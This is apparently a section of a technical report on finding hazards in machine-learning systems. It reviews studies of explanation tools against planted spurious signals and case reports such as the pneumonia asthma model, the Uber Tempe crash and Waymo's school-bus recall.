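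HUDD, SAFE and SEDE also cannot detect a network's reliance on a spurious signal that predicts the correct answer throughout the test set, because that reliance produces no errors to group. Finding such a signal before it fails in use requires examining how the network reaches its correct answers.

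## User tests and interviews on explanation tools

Explanation tools might expose a spurious signal that error clustering misses. Researchers have tested these tools by deliberately training faulty networks, then measuring whether the explanations reveal the fault or checking whether people who read them notice it. Interviews with practitioners add evidence about ordinary projects.

### Networks with a planted spurious signal

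In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used three collections of images: 12,282 hand radiographs that a network sorts into five stages of a child's development, 5,778 knee radiographs graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. If the pre-puberty radiographs carry the tag, a network can learn to predict "pre-puberty" from the tag and rely little on the bones.

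To confirm that a network had learned this, they added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes and measured the proportion it then moved to the altered class. They call this proportion the spurious score. They labelled a network faulty if the score was above 0.85, and clean if its scores for all signals and classes were below 0.1.

They then tested three kinds of explanation tool:

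- Four attribution methods, which produce heatmaps from the gradients of the network's output.
- TCAV, a concept-based tool. The user supplies images that share a concept, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag", and a simple classifier finds the direction *v* in one of the network's layers that separates them from other images. The sensitivity of a class score *f* to the concept is ∇f · v. If the gradient is (3, 1) and *v* is (0.8, 0.6), the sensitivity is 3.0, so a small step towards the concept raises the score.
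- Influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on one test result. Jia and colleagues used the same technique on their ventilator data.

Adebayo and colleagues measured the visual similarity of heatmaps on a scale where two random images score close to 0 and identical images score 1. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across the four attribution methods for the hand radiographs.

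| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Good result | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Faulty network on images with the signal, against an ideal map that marks only the signal | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Cause for concern | Faulty and clean networks on images without the signal | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | Faulty and clean networks on images with the signal | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

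The heatmaps marked the tag when the image contained it, but they did not mark the blurred background even in images that had it. They also marked the tag for clean networks that did not use it, and these maps had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 with the ideal map of a faulty network. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the network relies on the tag. *Feature salience* (2026) reports experiments with watermarks and image lightness, and similarly argues that explanations depend on how conspicuous a feature is, whether or not it is informative for the task.

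The "cause for concern" measure models the case of an engineer who does not know about the signal and sees only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps do not reveal the fault in this case. Their figures support this less clearly than the text suggests, because three of the four methods score between 0.35 and 0.39 for the tag, which is weak similarity by their own rule. The heatmaps of faulty and clean networks did differ, but those of two clean networks with different starting weights may differ just as much, and an engineer with only one network has nothing to compare it with.

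TCAV revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested those concepts. When they tested only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between faulty and clean networks. TCAV did raise fewer false alarms than the heatmaps.

Influence functions also worked if the user started from a test image that contained the signal, because more of the top-ranked training images then contained it too. However, the share of top-ranked images from the correct class also rose in faulty networks. Engineers often read a high share as a sign of a good model, so the tool could increase their confidence in a faulty one.

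### What 200 people made of the explanations

In the second part of the study, 200 participants judged dog-breed classifiers, some clean and some faulty. About half had trained a model before, while 52 had no familiarity with machine learning. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups and warned only one of them about possible spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

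| Information shown | Clean, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Clean, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the participants who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty models.

Heatmaps and concept scores still had some effect on unwarned participants, who rated faulty models one point below clean ones and significantly lower than participants who saw only predictions did. But their rating for faulty models was 3, the middle of the scale, which suggests they were undecided, not that they had identified a hazard. The influential training images made people equally doubtful about clean and faulty models.

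Random assignment makes this good evidence about the effect of the warning. It is weaker evidence about safety engineers, who know their product, have more time than a study participant, and can run further tests when an explanation looks odd.

### Why success with a known signal says little about unknown hazards

A heatmap can expose the tag only if the engineer has an image that contains it and asks about the class the tag belongs to. TCAV also requires the engineer to collect examples of tags. An engineer who takes these steps deliberately already suspects the tag.

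An engineer might come across the signal by chance, depending on how common it is. If 2 per cent of the available images have a tag and the engineer inspects the heatmaps of 50 random images, the probability of seeing no tag is 0.98⁵⁰, about 36 per cent. Even an image that contains a signal such as the blur may not help the engineer find it.

An engineer who already suspects the tag can test it more directly by pasting it into images and counting how many answers change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to sort their networks. If 900 of 1,000 answers change, the engineer has an error rate for a risk calculation, which no heatmap provides. The explanation tools therefore work best when engineers already suspect a signal, which is when they need the tools least. Hazard identification also has to find signals that nobody has listed, and success with a listed signal does not measure that ability.

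### The reply: information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the similarity measures are hard to interpret and cannot compare different kinds of tool. In one check, a heatmap of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, compared with 1 for a perfect heatmap. They ask instead whether explanations contain any information about a fault, even if no person can see it.

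Their method replaces the person with a second model, a classifier that looks at one explanation and decides whether it came from a faulty network. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean networks. The classifier learned from labelled explanations of 70 networks of each kind, and they tested it on the remaining 30 of each. In theory, the error measure of an ideal classifier, in bits, is

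loss = 1 − D,

where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of faulty and clean networks. *D* is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap. Real classifiers were not close enough to ideal for this to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report plain accuracy as the Explainer Divergence Score. Guessing gives 50 per cent.

The images came from dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of simple computer-generated shapes. The signals were a small square in one corner, a stripe, and noise over the whole image.

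| Images and signal | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

All three kinds of tool did better than guessing. Most surprisingly, the classifier could still recognise faulty networks from heatmaps of images that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the altered class. On 3dshapes it did so at least 98 per cent of the time, although Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that a person could use. On dSprites it did so only 59 to 69 per cent of the time.

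This contradicts a strong reading of Adebayo's result, that explanations contain nothing about unknown signals, but it is consistent with the user study, because a person without a clean comparison model could not use the information. The classifier learned from 140 labelled networks, all trained for the same task, whereas an engineer normally has one network of unknown quality. The signal was also unknown only in a limited sense, since Cardozo and colleagues had to choose it to train the faulty networks, and they tested each classifier on the same signal it had learned from. An engineer who could name the signal could test for it by pasting it into images, without training 200 networks.

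Accuracy measured on equal numbers of faulty and clean networks also makes the method look more reliable than it would be if faulty networks were less common. In a set of 100 faulty and 900 clean networks, a classifier that is right 80 per cent of the time for both kinds would flag 80 faulty networks and 180 clean ones, so only 31 per cent of the networks it flagged would be faulty.

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) proposes a method closer to an engineer's situation, since it needs only the trained network and a set of images without labels for the suspected bias. It splits the network's internal activity into separate concepts and uses gradients to pick out those that may be spurious. Suppressing these concepts substantially improved accuracy for the worst-performing group on two standard benchmarks, one of birds and one of faces. Researchers already know the spurious signals in these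 benchmarks well, so the result does not show how often the method would reveal a new one.

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) points out that domain experts still often have to inspect such a method's findings by hand, because unusual model behaviour may be medically valid but rarely needed.

### Do people recognise a bad explanation?

An explanation tool can display the right information and still fail if its users don't recognise the problem it reveals. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested this with 59 participants and a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. The explanation for each judgement was a set of five other images that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If all five showed the same background, the AI was apparently using the background, which has nothing to do with danger in these pictures. An instruction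 video had warned participants that too much similarity between the images casts doubt on whether an AI will recognise other scenes.

On a scale from 0 to 100, participants sensibly rated the AI higher when the person's distance from the tracks was the same across images (60.1) than when it varied (48.5). Ratings did not differ significantly between constant backgrounds (55.0) and varied ones (53.6). Forty participants had no clear preference about the background, 14 preferred it constant, and only five preferred it varied, which is what a safety engineer should prefer. In some cases where distance and direction varied, participants even gave higher ratings when the background was constant, although an AI that used the background as a shortcut would produce that pattern.

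Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have ignored the background because they were judging whether each feature matters for danger, and the background does not. The participants were novices and the AI was simulated, so the study cannot show how railway experts would do with a real system. But the explanations were accurate by design, so better algorithms would not solve the problem it found. The study also extends Adebayo's finding about warnings, since a general warning was not enough here. Müller and Klausing cite earlier studies in which concept-based explanations did help people detect bias, but these mostly used features that are easy to isolate, such as a watermark on a radiograph.

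Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps and found that they sometimes improve people's performance but often have no effect or even worsen it. The choice of attribution method had surprisingly little influence. When people had to assess the AI itself, heatmaps usually helped only if its prediction was wrong. This makes them less useful for finding spurious signals before release, when a network that relies on such a signal still predicts correctly.

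Poor explanations can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a crowdsourced study with 1,150 participants in which uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than no explanation did. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) cites a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model.

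Many studies don't address unknown hazards because they tell participants what to do. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students in six sessions marked which of a model's concepts were spurious. This design can show whether people sort a list of concepts sensibly when asked, but not whether they would look for a problem unprompted.

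### A blind audit without explanation tools

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) replaced both the human reviewer and the explanation tool. They trained eight models on data from a stroke trial and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. Some copies, for example, underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients by one unit of log-odds, which lowers a prediction of 50 per cent to 27 per cent. Other copies reversed the effect of a risk factor or added an implausible jump at a certain age, blood pressure or time since the stroke began.

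GPT-6 Astra, a language model, audited each of the 24 models three times and could only submit patient data and read the predictions. It was told to look for problems but not that flaws had been planted. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. A conventional script found the flaw in all 24 models, but it had been written with the three kinds of flaw in mind.

Each audit also produced about 11 checkable problem reports, and 60 per cent of these reports failed a check that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, while 15 per cent of all checkable reports described something that was not in the model. An engineer would need to test every report before acting on it.

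This is the most encouraging result for finding faults that the auditor has not been told about, and it came from systematic queries instead of heatmaps. It may not carry over to camera-based systems, because nobody can list every property of a road image, while the stroke models had 25 named inputs that an auditor could vary one at a time. The study also did not test whether an auditor would notice a signal that a model had learned from biased training data, because Liu and Yang added the flaws to the models' outputs.

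### What fifteen experts reported

Controlled tests use artificial faults, so it is also useful to learn from people who work on real systems. For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts in explainable AI (XAI) and certification between January and March 2024. The experts found XAI useful for checking during development whether a model's behaviour is plausible, discovering errors and bias, and understanding the data better. They saw little potential for using it to assure that a system is safe.

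Several interviewees described successes with explanation tools. One had found errors in an image application, and another had found bias in a text application. Failures were also common. Explanations were too complex for their users, experts had no time to study them, or nobody knew enough about the subject to verify a suggested correlation. One interviewee's tools missed frequency-based features in time series, much as heatmaps fail to mark a blur. Many projects used SHAP because it is free and easy to apply, although the interviewees doubted its reliability.

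In the researchers' summary of the interviews, eight experts expected explanation tools to have a medium impact on certification, three expected a low to medium impact, three a low impact, and one a medium to high impact. The more favourable experts had often used the tools successfully. They argued that finding defects early serves the purpose of certification even without a numerical measure, but they regarded explanations as a small piece of evidence beside tests and formal verification.

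Two interviewees raised a practical difficulty with using explanations as certification evidence. Certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard, but assume that the evidence itself is correct. An explanation tool can produce incorrect evidence even when the manufacturer is honest, as the false alarms in Adebayo's experiments show. Either the manufacturer would have to guarantee that the explanation is correct, which is hardly possible today, or the certifier would need enough expertise to examine how the tool produced it.

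This matters for cars because, according to Fresz and colleagues, ISO 21448 recommends analysing the interpretability of machine learning software to show that its decisions rest on relevant data rather than artefacts. A manufacturer that uses only heatmaps for this analysis could miss a signal like the blur.

Interviews can show what experts believe and which problems they meet, but not how often a tool works. An interviewee can remember an error that a heatmap revealed but has no record of the errors it did not reveal. Fresz and colleagues also recruited participants through their own networks, all of whom came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. The researchers expect that more interviews with similarly informed people would add little. That may be true, but engineers in other countries or in companies that do not use these tools might answer differently.

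Later publications do not yet provide a stronger survey. The interviews in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) took place between December 2023 and September 2024, so they are hardly more recent, and they concern software that processes text. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that railway engineers use the tools to investigate incidents as well as to debug, but they did not conduct a survey.

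*Explainable AI* (2026), a position paper, is more optimistic and proposes explainability as a route to formal certification. It argues that attribution and causal tools can show whether a system relies on physically meaningful features or on spurious correlations. The paper presents this as a research direction and does not test it.

A manufacturer could run such a test on its own product by planting several signals in copies of its training data and training a network on each copy. Reviewers would examine these networks alongside some clean ones, without knowing which are which, and the manufacturer would count the signals they find and the false alarms they raise. A certifier could assess those two rates more easily than a set of plausible heatmaps, though the rates would apply only to the kinds of signal the manufacturer had thought to plant.

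## Case reports of hazards found before use and through accidents

Case reports describe hazards that arose in ordinary work, unlike planted signals, which are faults inserted to test whether reviewers can find them. Teams caught some of these hazards before anyone relied on the model, and learned of others from a crash or a traffic citation.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, an American research project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The models predicted each patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit people at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient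 who survived.)

Another model in the project consisted of readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the model's predictions to decide whom to admit would have sent home asthma patients who needed that care to survive.

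The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed it, for example by retraining without the asthma patients, but they could not tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women also received intensive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression. That model had the same fault, but in the form of a single negative weight that anyone could see and change.

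Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data from the project, on 14,199 patients, with a more accurate kind of readable model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here *p* is the probability of death and β₀ is a baseline. Each *fⱼ* is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each *fᵢⱼ* is a surface for a pair of features. Training can give the curves any shape, whereas logistic regression allows only straight lines. The pneumonia model has 46 features and ten pairs, so 56 graphs show the whole model. A doctor reads a patient's value off each graph and adds up the results.

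The baseline is about −2.2, which means a 10 per cent risk of death. For an 86-year-old, the age graph adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5 °C adds about 1. The total is then −0.85, a 30 per cent risk. If this patient also has asthma and the asthma graph subtracts 0.3 (an illustrative value), the predicted risk falls to 24 per cent. If a doctor redraws the graph so that asthma adds 0.3, the predicted risk is 37 per cent instead.

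Caruana and colleagues found the old asthma pattern in the graphs, along with several others that looked odd:

| Pattern in the graphs | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| Asthma lowers the risk | Intensive care |
| Chronic lung disease and past chest pain lower the risk | Perhaps earlier and more aggressive care |
| Heart rates from 40 to 120 make no difference | The data contain no such values, because staff apparently recorded normal rates as 0 |
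| The risk jumps at ages 67 and 86 | Perhaps retirement, different treatment of the very old, or chance |
| The risk falls above age 100 | Probably overfitting, as there are few such patients |

The readable model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the readable model was almost as accurate as they were.

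Defining the models' intended use should have exposed the asthma hazard. The models predicted who would die *given the usual care*, while a hospital needs to know who would die *without admission*. In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) calls the pneumonia model good for a health insurer but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. A HAZOP-style question about each input, such as what doctors do differently for a patient with asthma, might have revealed the problem without any model, but nobody seems to have asked it before the rule appeared.

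### The argument for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rely on models designed to be readable, rather than on black boxes with explanations added. An explanation that matched a black box on every input would make the black box unnecessary, so the explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and the user does not know which. The graphs of the pneumonia model, by contrast, show exactly how it computes its predictions.

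In the pneumonia case, the rule-based model exposed the asthma pattern but had no rules about chest pain or heart disease. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, the original neural network had probably learned to associate these with lower risk too, and the researchers did not know it at the time. Reviewing a readable model alongside a black box therefore reveals only those faults in the black box that also appear in the readable model. In another set of slides, Caruana (2017) asks what other bad patterns would remain in the network after someone had removed the asthma problem.

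An attribution method could probably have found the asthma pattern too. Jia and colleagues ranked the inputs of their ventilator network by average influence, and a similar ranking that also showed the direction of each influence would probably show that asthma lowered the predicted risk. With the readable model, however, the reviewer can be sure of having seen all of it, including its behaviour for small groups of patients that an average would hide.

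That advantage shrinks as models grow. Caruana and colleagues also built a readable model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, but it has more than 4,000 terms. They illustrate it with the top six terms for each of three patients. A medical expert could in principle read all the graphs, but few would. The argument hardly applies to a pedestrian detector, because nobody could interpret a curve for the brightness of one pixel.

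Correcting the model is also harder than it looks. The graphs show correlations, and Caruana and colleagues warn that the graphs change when developers add or remove a feature and retrain. If developers deleted asthma and retrained, a related feature such as wheezing could take over part of its effect. Redrawing the graph by hand avoids this, but the data cannot supply the corrected risk because so few asthma patients went without intensive treatment. A doctor has to estimate it, and the safety case should present the figure as a doctor's estimate.

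### X-rays from different hospitals

Networks that read medical images can pick up a similar fault from how hospitals collect the images. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.93 on new images from these two institutions but only 0.82 on images from Indiana.

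About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of those from NIH. Mount Sinai therefore supplied some 92 per cent of all the pneumonia images but only 20 per cent of the others. A model that recognised nothing but the hospital would rank a pair of images correctly if the pneumonia image came from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, and would be right half the time if both came from the same place. Its AUC would be

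0.92 × 0.80 + ½ × (0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86,

without any information about the lungs. Recognising the hospital turned out to be easy. Another network did it almost perfectly, and its heatmaps highlighted, among other things, the markers that technicians place in the image to show left and right.

Validation at an outside hospital caught this hazard, and the heatmaps then helped explain it. Someone who looked at the heatmaps without knowing about the performance drop in Indiana might have dismissed a bright spot on a marker as a false alarm.

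### Fog as a missing input

The readable model in the pneumonia case was itself a candidate for use, but such a model can also help examine a system's safety from outside. Kurzidem, Burton and Schleiss (2023) used one this way in *AI for Safety*, a study from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Germany. They trained a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, to estimate safety, then examined clusters of data to find where and why the estimates were inadequate.

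A weak estimate can come from the input features, the data or the forest itself, so Kurzidem and colleagues checked each level and narrowed the cause down by elimination. Suppose two groups of scenes have the same speed, distance and rainfall, but the system performs well in one and badly in the other. If there are plenty of examples of both and a stronger forest cannot tell them apart either, the scenes must differ in something that nobody recorded. In the case study, the missing input was fog density. Kurzidem and colleagues link this to the "unknown unknowns" of ISO 21448.

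A readable model helped analysts add fog to the list of triggering conditions, where it belonged, but an experienced driver would probably have named it within minutes. The case shows that analysts can leave an obvious condition out of a model's inputs and that a systematic search can reveal the gap. It is weaker evidence that such a search would find a condition experts could not have thought of.

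### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The table is condensed from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

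| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Stationary and next lane in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's way, so the car plans to steer round it |
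| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way; the system suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Warning sound and a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator turns the wheel |

Radar detected the woman when she was more than 100 metres away. Nothing was broken, so this was a functional insufficiency.

Classification is the part of such a system that developers normally train on data, and it never produced the answer "pedestrian". That error need not have been fatal, because a car should also brake for a bicycle, a vehicle or an unknown object that is crossing its path. It became fatal through rules that engineers had written:

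- Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions. It kept treating the woman as something new, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road.
- The system assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a lane travel along it and that unknown objects stay where they are. It did not give pedestrians away from a crossing the goal of crossing the road.
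- If avoiding a collision required hard braking, the system waited one second, to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. If a crash was still unavoidable within its braking limits, it did not brake hard merely to soften the impact.
- Volvo's own emergency brake switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not rank two conflicting commands.

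By a rough calculation, braking without the delay would have reduced the impact speed. When the delay began, the car was travelling at about 70 km/h and was some 22 metres from the point of impact. At the braking force that police established for this car and road, it could have stopped in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit the pedestrian, but slowly. With Uber's limits on how hard the car could brake and how quickly the force could build up, it would have hit her at about 55 km/h. The actual impact speed was 63 km/h.

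Volvo simulated how its factory brake would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The brake acted 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them. In the other three, the impact speed was below 16 km/h. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but the British organisation Thatcham Research found in a track test that the brake either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or greatly reduced the car's speed.

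Uber relied on the operator as the main protection, then weakened that protection in autumn 2017 by cutting the number of people in each car from two to one. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and looked up about one second before the crash. The NTSB names her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. The cars had cameras that faced the operator, but the company rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked hers. Uber's self-driving group had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager.

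Hazard identification should have caught the danger well before the crash, because a person crossing away from a crosswalk is a foreseeable hazard. Uber's operators routinely encountered such people, its training course prepared them for it, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. One department knew of the hazard, but the department responsible for the design did not account for it. STPA would have suited the problem because the one-second delay withheld a command when it was needed.

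An explanation tool could have added little. A heatmap might have shown why the classifier switched between "vehicle" and "bicycle", but the log already recorded that it did. The rules that allowed this switching to lead to a crash were in ordinary code that any engineer at the company could read.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's position history when the object was reclassified, to allow for pedestrians who cross anywhere, and to remove the delay. It also moved its radars to another frequency, which resolved the technical conflict and let Volvo's brake stay on. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber had designed the changes with this crash in mind, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar situation.

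### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that shows flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on while children could still be crossing. Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars and described the problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

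The fault came from combining two functions that had not caused this behaviour separately. Waymo's cars had long included features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, such as public and school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off to clear the way. The filing does not specify whether the prediction method is a learned component.

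| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| 22 September | First known case, found through Waymo's own monitoring |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all the affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions. Testing after the change should have caught the fault, if the test ran long enough. A scenario that ended once the car had stopped for the bus would have passed, because the error came afterwards.

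Monitoring worked better, with the update starting about six weeks after the first known case. But the violations continued. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 violations by late January, including some after the recall. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. Atlanta's count starts three months before the release that Waymo blamed, so some of the nine may have had another cause.

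On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus, ahead of every other vehicle. It then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car had already stopped, and the human check that should have made it safer caused the violation.

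Perception may be another cause. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo met the school district in December to review data on different light patterns and conditions. In a fault tree, all these causes would be under one OR gate, so removing one would leave the others in place.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to determine whether the remedy had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had reported the update complete. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The two accounts are consistent if the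 recall update was inadequate but later changes worked.

A heatmap of the camera image would probably have been misleading about the original fault, because it might well have highlighted the flashing lights and the stop arm and so suggested that the car understood the situation. A record of why the car chose to move would have been more useful. So would a simulator run with the yielding feature switched off, which is the kind of intervention Yaacov and colleagues use to find necessary causes. The remote assistant's mistake happened outside the model, so no explanation tool would have covered it.

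Two other recalls concern conditions that Waymo's software handled badly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that may slow but not stop for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads. Another NHTSA recall notice covers cars that may drive into closed construction zones on freeways. Waymo has restricted freeway driving, which avoids the triggering condition while the company develops a remedy for the insufficiency.

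### Missing denominators

None of these cases provides enough data to calculate how often failures occur. *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas* reports Waymo's statement to CBS News that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week across the country. If there were 5,000 encounters a week over the 17 weeks to mid-January, or 85,000 in all, two dozen violations would be about one in 3,500 encounters. But the two dozen come from Austin alone, and if a tenth of the encounters took place there, the city's rate would be about one in 350. Other cities may have had violations that no bus camera recorded. Waymo also compares its cars with human drivers, who committed more than 10,000 such violations a year in Austin, but nobody reports how many school buses those drivers encountered.

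The number of hazards that teams miss before release is even harder to estimate. A hazard enters the literature when someone finds it or when it hurts someone. If 100 hospitals used models with a fault like the asthma pattern and one noticed, there would be one published success and no record of the other 99. Deaths among patients wrongly sent home would look like ordinary deaths from pneumonia, whereas a crash leaves a log and brings in investigators.

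Case reports also leave out the time people spend on explanations that lead nowhere. Caruana and colleagues point to seven odd patterns in their pneumonia model and trace only the asthma and heart rate patterns to a definite source. The other five may be hazards, harmless facts about the patients, or accidents of the sample. To calculate a false alarm rate, a team would have to list every suspicious pattern before investigating any, then publish the outcome for each, including the false alarms.
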